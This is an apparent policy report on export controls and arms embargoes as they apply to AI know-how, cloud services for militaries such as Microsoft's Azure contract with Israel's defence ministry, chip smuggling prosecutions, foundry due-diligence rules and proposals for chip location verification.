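The US-person rule applies to Americans for life, wherever they live. An American who has lived in Shanghai for 20 years is still bound by it, while a German colleague who has also settled there is no longer resident in the EU and may fall outside Article 8. Critics can fairly say that the American rule burdens people for where they were born. Defenders can reply that it forbids particular work and leaves people free to travel, emigrate and take most jobs. That reply is weaker for a specialist in repairing chip machines, whose whole trade may be forbidden.

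Americans can end the duty by giving up their citizenship, as Yin appears to have done. Gericke was no longer a citizen after February 2017, but the duty still covered the year he had already worked for DarkMatter. Because of this rule, the United States may lose the loyalty of some of the people it most wants to influence.

The text of the EAR protects research freedom better by excluding "fundamental research", meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Research can lose this protection when a sponsor imposes such restrictions. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, under the arms export law for giving a Chinese and an Iranian student access to data from an Air Force project on drones. He was sentenced to four years in prison.

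Leading AI companies already keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons, so the exclusion doesn't cover it. They can share it with foreign staff only because BIS has not listed it. If BIS added frontier training methods to the Commerce Control List, a multinational research team could need a licence for an ordinary meeting. This is the strongest objection to controlling AI know-how through deemed exports, and the disruption at Anthropic in June 2026 suggests it is a practical one.

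Nationality is also a poor measure of risk. An engineer from Beijing who becomes a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian under the deemed-export rule, whatever ties he keeps in China. A dissident with a Chinese passport counts as Chinese until she gains residence or protection elsewhere. Employers add to the problem when they exclude more people than the law requires. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had misread the ITAR and kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a project. American employment law generally forbids such discrimination unless another law requires it, so an employer that applies export controls too broadly can violate employment law.

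A rule based on the employer and the purpose of the work would avoid some of this unfairness, and the exemption for Americans at allied companies already does so in part. But a government would still need some link to the person giving the advice in order to punish them. When no goods move, that link is usually the person's citizenship, residence or presence in the country.

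## Do the controls reach military contractors and firms that serve armed forces?

Armed forces hire private companies to run and repair their equipment, and sometimes to fight. They also buy commercial services, such as data storage and translation, from firms that also sell them to banks. Arms embargoes and export controls focus on weapons sales, so they cover these services unevenly.

### When a government hands a system to its contractor

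A licence for an arms export usually names the government that will receive the weapon. To keep the weapon there, exporting states ask for an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the arms and for what. It usually includes a promise not to pass them on without the exporting state's consent. EU members have agreed to license arms exports only if they have reliable knowledge of the end use, which generally means a certificate or another official document. For classified articles and "significant military equipment", the US State Department has its own form, the DSP-83, which the exporter, the foreign consignee and the end user all sign.

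Under the ITAR, the holder of a defense article needs the State Department's written approval before passing it to a user or destination, or putting it to a use, not stated on the licence. If the US government makes the sale, the Arms Export Control Act requires the buying country to promise not to give the article to "anyone not an officer, employee, or agent of that country" without the president's consent. The EAR are looser, because BIS requires a licence to hand over a dual-use item only if the item would need one for the contractor receiving it.

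A contractor's position depends on whether it takes possession and whether it counts as an agent. Suppose an air force has licensed American software that identifies vehicles in drone footage. Giving a copy to a private firm that analyses footage in the firm's own offices is a retransfer and needs consent. The answer is less clear if the firm's analysts work at the air force's terminals. The ITAR treat some contract staff as an organisation's regular employees, provided they work for it full time and exclusively, on its premises and under its direction.

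The air force could also run the program itself and send the firm only the resulting lists of vehicles. The certificate would ordinarily not cover these lists, because they are not the program. The firm could then use thousands of them to copy much of the program's ability by distillation.

A certificate is also hard to enforce, because it is only the buyer's promise, and the usual penalty for a government that breaks it is the loss of future sales. CNN reported in 2019 that Saudi Arabia and its allies had passed American weapons to militias in Yemen despite such promises. The State Department checks some deliveries abroad under its Blue Lantern programme, but it opens only a few hundred cases a year, compared with tens of thousands of licences. Software would be harder to check than weapons, because an inspector can compare the serial numbers of missiles in a depot with a list but has no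 similar way to find out how many copies of a program exist.

### Private military companies

Private military companies sell military services, from guarding convoys to flying combat missions. The Security Council's embargo on Libya bans the supply of armed mercenaries, and the Council used the same wording in its embargoes on the Central African Republic in 2013 and South Sudan in 2018.

The main definition of "mercenary" in the law of war, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, is narrower than the word suggests. A person must meet six conditions at once, including being recruited to fight, actually taking part in the fighting, and doing so mainly for private gain. A company's analyst who runs targeting software from an office may not count as taking part in the fighting. The embargoes can still cover his work, because they also ban technical assistance related to military activities.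 In 2021 the UN's experts on Libya described a private operation, planned in 2019, to supply one side in the civil war with attack helicopters, surveillance aircraft, and help with drones and cyber operations. They treated it as a breach of the embargo, although most of the staff were not there as infantry.

Exemptions can let military contractors past an embargo. In late 2017, the committee overseeing the arms embargo on the Central African Republic allowed Russia to send weapons and 175 instructors to train government troops. Russia described 170 of them as civilians, and researchers later linked them to the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company.

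No treaty regulates military contractors as a class. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the work on the Montreux Document, which 17 states completed in September 2008. About 60 states now support it, but Russia does not. The document restates existing law and recommends 73 non-binding practices. It says a state that hires a contractor should examine the company's record and training, check that it acquires its weapons lawfully, and consider whether the job could draw its staff into the fighting. The state where the company works should license it, and the company's home state should consider doing so. The hiring state keeps its duties under the law of war and may not contract out tasks that the law reserves for officials, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp.

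The Montreux Document does not mention AI. A government could apply its advice on training and lawful equipment to a contractor's targeting software, but is not obliged to. The EU's AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, whatever type of organisation uses it. According to a United Nations record, the UN working group on mercenaries presented a "call to action" on regulating military and security companies to the General Assembly in October 2023.

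Export controls can still restrict sales to a private military company. BIS put Wagner on the Entity List in 2017 and designated it a military end user in December 2022, which brought more foreign-made goods under the restrictions. But any listed company can get round them by buying under a new name.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company that sells ordinary cloud services to an army may face no export rule. The United States has no arms embargo on Israel, and BIS's published view is that renting out computers is a service rather than an export. When newspapers accused Microsoft of helping the Israeli military spy on Palestinians, the company therefore judged the accusation by its own terms of service.

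In May 2025, after complaints from employees, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it sold software, professional services, cloud storage and AI, including translation, to Israel's defence ministry. It said an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used these products to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds.

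On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation alleging that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence service, had since 2022 stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) reports that intelligence officers told the journalists the military had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. According to leaked documents, the Israeli military stored 11,500 terabytes of data, mostly in the Netherlands and partly in Ireland. Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager After Azure Stored 200 Million Hours* (2026) describes this as 200 million hours of intercepted calls, but that figure is a conversion from the volume of data. The Decoder notes that it was unclear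 whether all the data belonged to Unit 8200.

The Israeli military told the Guardian that its agreements with such companies were legally supervised and that it followed international law. It has also disputed reports that software chooses its targets. It says its AI systems help analysts and do not replace their decisions.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions held by a unit of the ministry, along with their storage and AI services. The decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel, and the company still supplies the ministry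 with software, cloud services and AI.

The investigators did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft says its privacy commitments forbid it. They read the company's own accounts, emails and documents, which could show that the ministry had bought storage but not what it had stored. Smith conceded that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, but not what the ministry answered.

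Covington finished its work without changing these findings, and Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*). The company promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries, and an anonymous channel for staff concerns. The head of its Israeli subsidiary had left the month before, after an inquiry into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. Microsoft declined to comment on that report.

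Critics doubt that such reviews can work. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice organisation, stresses that journalists found the misuse after Microsoft's own checks missed it. The EFF, an American digital rights group, praised Microsoft's response and urged Google and Amazon, which also serve the ministry, to follow Microsoft's example.

Microsoft's cutoff probably had little effect on Unit 8200. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian's finding that the unit seemed to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted. Sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither the military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's questions about this. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel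 office's defense ties*, citing Globes, reports that by May 2026 the ministry had moved some of its systems to Amazon and Google, and that observers expected it to renew its main Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale.

A customer can also negotiate an exemption from a company's terms of service. In October 2025 the Guardian reported that Google and Amazon's contract for Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud programme, barred them from cutting off Israel even if the government broke their usual terms. Google denied that it was evading any legal obligation, and Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it made companies break the law was baseless. Unlike a company's own policy, a government ban would override such a clause.

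### Proposals to extend embargoes to technology

The best-known proposal comes from Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, an independent expert whose conclusions do not commit the UN. In *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (2025), a report to the Human Rights Council, Albanese accuses weapons makers, technology firms, banks and universities of sustaining Israel's occupation and what she calls a genocide in Gaza. She claims that Google's parent company and Amazon gave Israel "virtually government-wide access" to their cloud and AI (quoted in MV Republic's *New UN report names companies enabling Israel's genocide in Gaza*, 2025). She also claims that Microsoft and the Nimbus companies stepped in when the military's own cloud overloaded in October 2023.

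According to a summary by WILPF, a women's peace organisation that supports her report, Albanese recommends a full arms embargo that covers existing agreements and "dual-use items such as technology and civilian heavy machinery". She also wants states to consider surveillance technology under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate their control lists.

Albanese bases her case for a duty on companies on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a firm directly linked to abuses must use its influence to stop them or consider ending the relationship. She argues that rulings of the International Court of Justice, especially its 2024 opinion that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territories is unlawful, turn this into a responsibility to withdraw completely. Her argument is weak where it moves from states to companies, because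 the court addresses states and the Guiding Principles are not a treaty. Albanese writes that corporations have "still insufficient corresponding obligations". Her proposed embargo would create such an obligation, because governments would write it into national law.

Albanese sent her allegations to more than 45 of the entities named, and 18 replied. Israel's mission in Geneva called the report "legally groundless, defamatory and a flagrant abuse of her office". In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on her, citing among other things her letters to American companies. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, told reporters that governments conduct such arms sales and referred questions about them to the American government. Google has long said that Nimbus is not directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Palantir, an American data analysis company, denied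 any link to the Israeli targeting systems reported in the press, saying they existed before its 2024 partnership with the ministry.

Lockheed's answer assumes that a licence settles the matter. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) disputes this, citing RWM Italia, which sold munitions under an Italian licence to members of the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. In March 2023 a judge in Rome held that Italy had issued the licence in breach of national and international rules. ECCHR concludes that exporters of arms and dual-use goods should assess the risks themselves. By contrast, the EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence does not require companies to examine the distribution of controlled goods once a government has authorised the export.

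A few states have included dual-use items in a ban. In July 2025 twelve countries meeting in Bogotá, including Colombia, South Africa and Malaysia, pledged to stop transfers of arms and dual-use items to Israel. Spain enacted such a ban in Royal Decree-Law 10/2025, in force since 25 September 2025. It prohibits exports to Israel, and imports from it, of anything on the defence and dual-use control lists (Sáenz Pérez 2026, *Spain's Defence Policy Recalibration*). It also bars the transit of fuel with a possible military use, according to Cuatrecasas' *New developments in foreign trade with Israel*.

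Clyde & Co's *Spanish Royal Decree Law Israel-Gaza report* (2025) calls Spain's decree on Israel the country's first national arms embargo against a foreign state. Officials used to judge each application separately, but the decree leaves them no discretion. The cabinet can still allow exceptions in the "national interest" (Ara's *The arms embargo on Israel includes the revocation of ongoing contracts* (2025)). In December 2025 the cabinet let Airbus keep using Israeli technology in aircraft the company builds in Spain, according to press reports.

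Spain's arms embargo decree probably would not have stopped the Azure contract if Microsoft had kept the recordings in Madrid. The control lists cover goods, software and technology but not storage rental, and they generally exempt software that anyone can buy. Economy minister Carlos Cuerpo called the decree "a big step forward" and "pioneering" (AFP's *Spain approves 'total' arms embargo against Israel* (2025)).

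### Targeting software on a private cloud

Suppose the Netherlands bans arms sales to a country at war that is under no UN, EU or American embargo. The country's army has written its own targeting software, which combines intercepted calls with other records and suggests people to strike. The army runs this software in an American company's data centre in Amsterdam, where it also rents a general translation model.

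The army has not broken the Dutch ban, because an embargo binds suppliers. It may have broken its contract with the cloud company, and if it strikes civilians unlawfully, it breaks the law of war.

The army's program may be on the list of military items, which includes software made for military use, even though the cloud company has sold no weapon. EU arms rules treat sending such software abroad electronically as an export. If officers abroad download a listed program from Amsterdam, a prosecutor could accuse the company of exporting it. The company could answer that the program belongs to the army and that the officers chose to download it. BIS reasoned similarly about cloud providers in 2009. If the officers only see the results on a screen, the program has not left the Netherlands.

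The width of the Dutch ban decides most of the other cases:

| What the company does | Ban on weapons only | Ban that adds listed dual-use items, as in Spain | Ban that also names cloud and AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents out storage and processors | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Sells translations by a general AI model | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Ships listed dual-use servers to the army | Allowed, with any ordinary licence | Forbidden | Forbidden |
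| Lets officers download listed military software | Disputed | Disputed | Forbidden |
| Sends engineers to adapt the targeting software | Forbidden if the ban covers technical assistance | Forbidden if the ban covers technical assistance | Forbidden |

American law also requires the engineers in the last row to get the State Department's approval for a defense service, whether or not there is an embargo. The State Department could argue that hosting the software also helps the army "use" a defense article, but that would stretch rules written for training and repair. BIS would have a clearer rule if the customer were Chinese military intelligence, which US persons may not support without a licence. The US government can therefore already restrict a cloud contract as a service, but only for the few countries that BIS has chosen.

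Other laws may apply where the arms rules do not. EU privacy law can cover data that a company processes in Europe for a foreign customer, and Tech Times reports that Ireland's data protection regulator received a complaint about the Azure recordings. Executives could also face prosecution for complicity if they knew that their service was contributing to war crimes. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Occupied Palestinian Territories* notes that Albanese wants prosecutors to bring such cases. However, prosecutors would have little evidence of knowledge if the company never looked at its customers' files.

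### Arguments about banning the service

Supporters of a wider ban can argue that an army may gain more from computing power than from another shipment of rifles. A ban on services would take effect sooner than a ban on sales, because a cloud company can switch off an account, as Microsoft did. A legal ban would also cover every cloud company in the country that imposed it, so an army could not move its data to a competitor there.

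The main objection is that an army uses the same account for payroll, hospitals and defence against hackers. A ban on all services to a defence ministry would be easy to follow, but it would end these uses too. It would also have outlawed Microsoft's emergency support after the attacks of 7 October 2023, which Microsoft says was meant to help rescue hostages. A ban limited to targeting or mass surveillance would allow these other uses, but the provider would have to find out what its customer was doing, and customers store secret files in commercial clouds only because the operator does not read them.

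An army can also prepare for a ban by having its cloud services hosted at home. Google and Amazon built data centres inside Israel under Nimbus, partly to keep government data out of reach of foreign regulators, according to The Decoder. Because the centres are in Israel, a law in Spain or the Netherlands could not close them.

A government could instead name specific units, as BIS does with foreign military-intelligence services, and forbid companies to serve them. Microsoft took a similar approach when it disabled one unit's subscriptions but kept the rest of the ministry as a customer. Under such a rule, a cloud company would have to check who holds an account but would not need to open any files. The named unit could still ask another part of the ministry to rent storage for it.

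## How are resellers, brokers, chip factories and banks made responsible?

A buyer that cannot order controlled goods in its own name usually finds someone who can. The Justice Department's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes one such route. Prosecutors accuse three men of sending servers containing restricted chips to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors did not name the maker, but *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, identifies it as Super Micro Computer. The indictment charges only the three men, who are presumed innocent.

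According to the prosecutors, brokers found the customers in China. Liaw and Chang then told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order the servers as if for its own use. The maker assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, of which at least $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks in spring 2025. When the maker's compliance staff came to audit the warehouse that August, the conspirators had allegedly filled it with thousands of dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection, cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies, using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels.

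Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that Company-1 was a Bangkok firm central to Thailand's national AI effort, and that Alibaba was one of several end customers. The prosecutors named neither company in their announcement.

American law gives everyone along this route a duty, but the duties differ:

| Participant | Part in the alleged scheme | Main duty under the EAR |
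|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Sold and shipped the servers | Clear up red flags, and get a licence if the true destination requires one |
| Company-1, as reseller | Ordered in its own name and sent the servers on | Get a licence for the reexport to China |
| Brokers | Found the Chinese buyers and staged the dummies | Give no help with a violation they know about |
| Logistics firm | Repacked and forwarded the servers | Forward nothing that it knows is moving illegally |
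| Banks | None alleged, though someone had to carry the payments | Finance nothing that they know breaks the rules |
| Chinese customers | Bought the servers | Buy or use nothing that they know someone exported illegally |

The maker's compliance staff were allegedly among those deceived, but one of its own directors ran the scheme. American courts generally attribute an employee's knowledge to his company if he acted within his job and at least partly for its benefit. A company can therefore be held responsible for a fraud even if it was also a victim.

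### Brokers

Governments wrote their main brokering rules for weapons. Under Part 129 of the ITAR, a person who arranges arms deals for others must register with the State Department, pay a yearly fee and report on the deals. Some deals also need advance approval. Financing, insuring or transporting weapons for someone else can count as brokering too. The rule covers Americans everywhere, foreigners in the United States, and foreign firms that Americans own or control. It would not cover a Taiwanese "fixer" working for himself in Taipei, even if he sold missiles. AI servers are dual-use goods, so the ITAR do not require their brokers to register.

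Article 10 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires each member state to regulate brokering within its jurisdiction. States may do this by making brokers register or get written permission. The article applies to the treaty's eight categories of conventional weapons, from battle tanks to small arms, which do not include computers.

Article 6 of the EU's Regulation 2021/821 covers anyone in the EU who arranges a sale of listed dual-use goods from one non-EU country to another. The broker needs a licence, or must notify the authorities, in the same cases as someone who gives technical assistance. A broker in Rotterdam who arranges for servers to go from Taiwan to a commercial AI developer in Shanghai would ordinarily need no EU brokering licence, because the servers are not meant for weapons or for an army. The regulation does not count transport, insurance or finance as brokering.

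The EAR have no register of brokers either, but their tenth general prohibition, which bans knowingly dealing in an item involved in a violation, applies more broadly than the brokering laws. It makes no exception for foreigners or for people who never handle the goods, so Sun's nationality does not protect him.

A prosecutor must still prove what the broker knew, which is easier when cameras have recorded him relabelling boxes. Compulsory registration for chip brokers would create an offence that is easier to prove, because an unregistered broker would break the law whatever he knew about the chips' destination. Smugglers would ignore the requirement, but server makers could refuse orders placed through anyone unregistered. The burden would fall on ordinary distributors, and the computer trade has many thousands of them.

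### Banks

Banks often see where the money comes from when the seller does not. In two American cases from 2025, prosecutors said that millions of dollars had come from China to pay for chips whose paperwork named other destinations.

In October 2024 BIS published guidance telling banks how to avoid breaking the tenth prohibition. BIS recommends checking new customers against its lists and reviewing completed payments for warning signs, such as a customer who refuses to say who will use the goods, or a last-minute change that routes payment through another country. It does not expect banks to examine every payment before it goes through, but for cross-border payments likely to involve exports, it recommends checking the parties in real time against certain lists, including the list of people who have lost their export privileges.

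The guidance created no new offence, but a bank that finds a warning sign and proceeds anyway may have the "knowledge" that makes it liable. American banks must also report suspicious transactions to the Treasury under money-laundering law, and the Treasury and BIS have asked them to mark reports that concern evasion of export controls.

A bank often can't tell from a payment message what is being bought, because the message usually contains only names, an amount and perhaps an invoice number. A bank that financed Company-1's orders would have seen the purchase contracts, but one that only passed on transfers might have seen nothing odd about a technology firm paying a server maker. Vague duties may also lead banks to close the accounts of small electronics traders, including honest ones.

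### The licence for five countries

Most of the middlemen in the American cases worked through Southeast Asia. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose countries that it thinks present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive, according to A&O Shearman. The United Arab Emirates has separate rules, under which BIS presumes approval.

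Chip imports alone are a poor measure of smuggling. The National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. But much of that demand came from data centres that lawfully rented chips to Chinese companies.

BIS reviews licence applications case by case. It considers national security, how well the destination country's export controls work, and whether that country cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review. A Malaysian hospital's chance of getting a licence therefore depends partly on its government's conduct. Small orders also need a licence, because the rule removed an exception that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for them.

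No licence is needed if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. Amazon can therefore keep equipping its data centres in Singapore. The exporter must still file a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exclusion makes sense insofar as BIS can inspect and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones.

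However, smugglers have also used American companies. In a Florida case, the front company was Janford Realtor, and a Texan firm admitted exporting chips illegally. A similar firm could claim to be equipping its own data centre in Malaysia. The seller's report is due on the first business day of the following month, so BIS might not learn of a 2 December shipment until 4 January. Company-1 allegedly sent half a billion dollars' worth of servers to China in less time.

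If the licence had existed in 2025, the maker would have needed BIS's approval before delivering to Company-1, provided that firm was in Thailand. BIS would have seen billions of dollars in orders from one buyer and could have asked what data centre they were for. Dummy servers might still have satisfied an inspector, but the conspirators would have had to lie to the government before each delivery, and those lies would have made them easier to prosecute later.

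### Chip factories and packagers

A Chinese company can also avoid resellers by designing its own chip and having a foreign foundry make it. In 2024 analysts found parts made by TSMC in an AI processor sold by Huawei, which American rules had cut off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC had apparently made the parts for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which it then stopped supplying. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, later reported that TSMC had made more than two million such parts for Huawei through intermediaries.

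BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that gave foundries "objective, bright-line rules" for spotting risky orders, in the words of the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a sufficiently advanced process, roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer, is a restricted data centre chip. It could overcome the presumption in three ways:

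- The designer was on BIS's list of approved designers, or belonged to a group of "authorised" designers from trusted places.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and attested that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company, which mounts and seals finished silicon, attested to the same limit.

A factory can check a chip's transistor count without trusting the customer, and the count is a rough guide to computing power. A phone chip might have 20 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

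The November 2026 rule largely closes the second and third ways for certain designers. It applies if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is based in a D:5 country, in one of two other groups of countries that BIS considers risky, or in one of the five countries that now need a licence. These designers generally need approval, even for a phone chip. A separate provision requires a licence to send a restricted data centre chip anywhere if its designer is neither approved nor authorised.

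Holland & Knight point out that designers headquartered in Israel cannot count as authorised. An Israeli start-up without approval would therefore face immediate disruption, even though the United States does not treat Israel as an adversary.

The rule burdens some innocent designers, but foundries are unusually good places to apply a control. Very few companies can make chips this advanced, and each receives the full design before production, whereas a reseller needs only a company registration and a warehouse. A designer could still hide behind a front company in an authorised country, as Huawei apparently hid behind other firms, and BIS would then depend on the foundry's own checks.

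### Prosecutions and settlements

On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department revealed a smuggling investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Donald Trump announced the H200 sales to China the same day, which overshadowed the investigation, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). A Texan firm, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

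The Janford Realtor case began a few weeks earlier in Florida. The Justice Department announced that 400 A100s had reached China and that law enforcement had stopped a shipment of 50 newer H200s. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reports instead that the group successfully shipped the H200s.

In a third case, the Justice Department accuses two Americans and a Chinese national of ordering servers in the names of Thai companies. One order, from October 2023, was for 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips.

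Companies that sold chipmaking technology to forbidden customers paid the largest penalties. Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, pleaded guilty over sales to a Chinese military university that used other names. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, settled with BIS over machines that went through its Korean subsidiary to SMIC, China's largest foundry.

| Case | Route | Value | Result |
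|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, July 2025 | Sales in China to a listed university under other names | About $45 million | Guilty plea, and over $140 million in penalties |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Florida, then Malaysia or Thailand | About $3.9 million in payments from China | Charges against four people |
| Hao Global, December 2025 | Relabelled chips shipped from the United States | At least $160 million | Guilty pleas, with up to 10 years in prison for Hsu |
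| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Massachusetts, then South Korea | About $126 million | Civil penalty of about $252 million |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun, March 2026 | United States, Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | At least $510 million | Charges, with up to 20 years on the main count |
| Thai company names, March 2026 | California, then Thailand | $170 million ordered | Charges against three people |

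The two settlements were with companies that had American lawyers, and American assets and licences to protect. Governments find it much harder to punish middlemen. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and a front company in Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur can simply close.

Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Commerce also claimed that penalties had risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration. That claim is hard to reconcile with the $300 million penalty that BIS imposed on Seagate, an American hard drive maker, in 2023 for sales to Huawei.

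### Megaspeed

The same joint statement was about Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Commerce began investigating it in 2024 for possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June, the same month BIS agents and Singapore's police inspected its premises. The Justice Department then took over. Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed when the statement was issued in November 2026.

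*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce dropped the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The Tribune's *Scandal-hit Jensen Huang quits as Nvidia CEO* reports that Megaspeed has said there is no evidence it exported chips to China, and that Singapore's authorities found too little evidence that the company's former executive Alice Huang had committed a crime.

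Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned on 12 November after reports of their relationship and of American suspicions that she worked for Chinese intelligence. The Justice Department had reached no conclusion about those suspicions, according to Reuters' account in the Korea Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the directors.

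On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List. It did not need a conviction to list them, but the listing came about two years after the investigation began. Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed on its own 17 months earlier, while other suppliers had no warning from the Entity List.

### How many chips get through

In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimate relies heavily on press reports and traders' claims.

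The indictments allow a partial check on the estimate. Prosecutors trace $510 million to a few weeks in 2025, which would have bought roughly 10,000 chips if each chip, with its share of the server, cost about $50,000. If the allegations hold, one group sent China as many chips in those weeks as the estimate's low end gives for all smugglers in 2024. The low end therefore looks implausible for 2025, but the indictments provide little evidence about the high end.

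Nvidia disagrees about the scale of diversion. In October 2026 it said the diversion that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That comparison leaves out any diversion that has not been found.

BIS has few people to look for the rest. In the 2024 fiscal year, it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff to cover every controlled product and country. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. As of 2025, a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The licence for five countries now adds applications to the agency's work. Company-1's orders alone came to more than ten times BIS's yearly budget.

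### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would shift some of this work to the chips by directing Commerce to require that advanced chips sent abroad carry a mechanism for checking whether anyone has diverted them. The version a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and let it choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits".

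Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that smugglers can prepare for scheduled visits, so inspectors must come at random or on short notice. The dummy servers in Company-1's warehouse support her point.

A location signal would be harder to fool. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 2-millisecond round trip means the chip is within about 200 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there cannot answer a Singapore server in under 38 milliseconds, even if it is reported to be in Singapore.

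Smugglers could still keep a chip offline, but its failure to respond would give the seller reason to investigate. They could also try to extract the key, or use a genuine chip in Johor to answer for one in Shanghai. That substitution would fail if each chip had its own key.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. According to Infobae, CSET also judged signals the cheapest option in September 2026.

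Nvidia has since moved towards tracking its chips. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI chip rental companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for American government audits. Three days later, according to Eastland, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed it.

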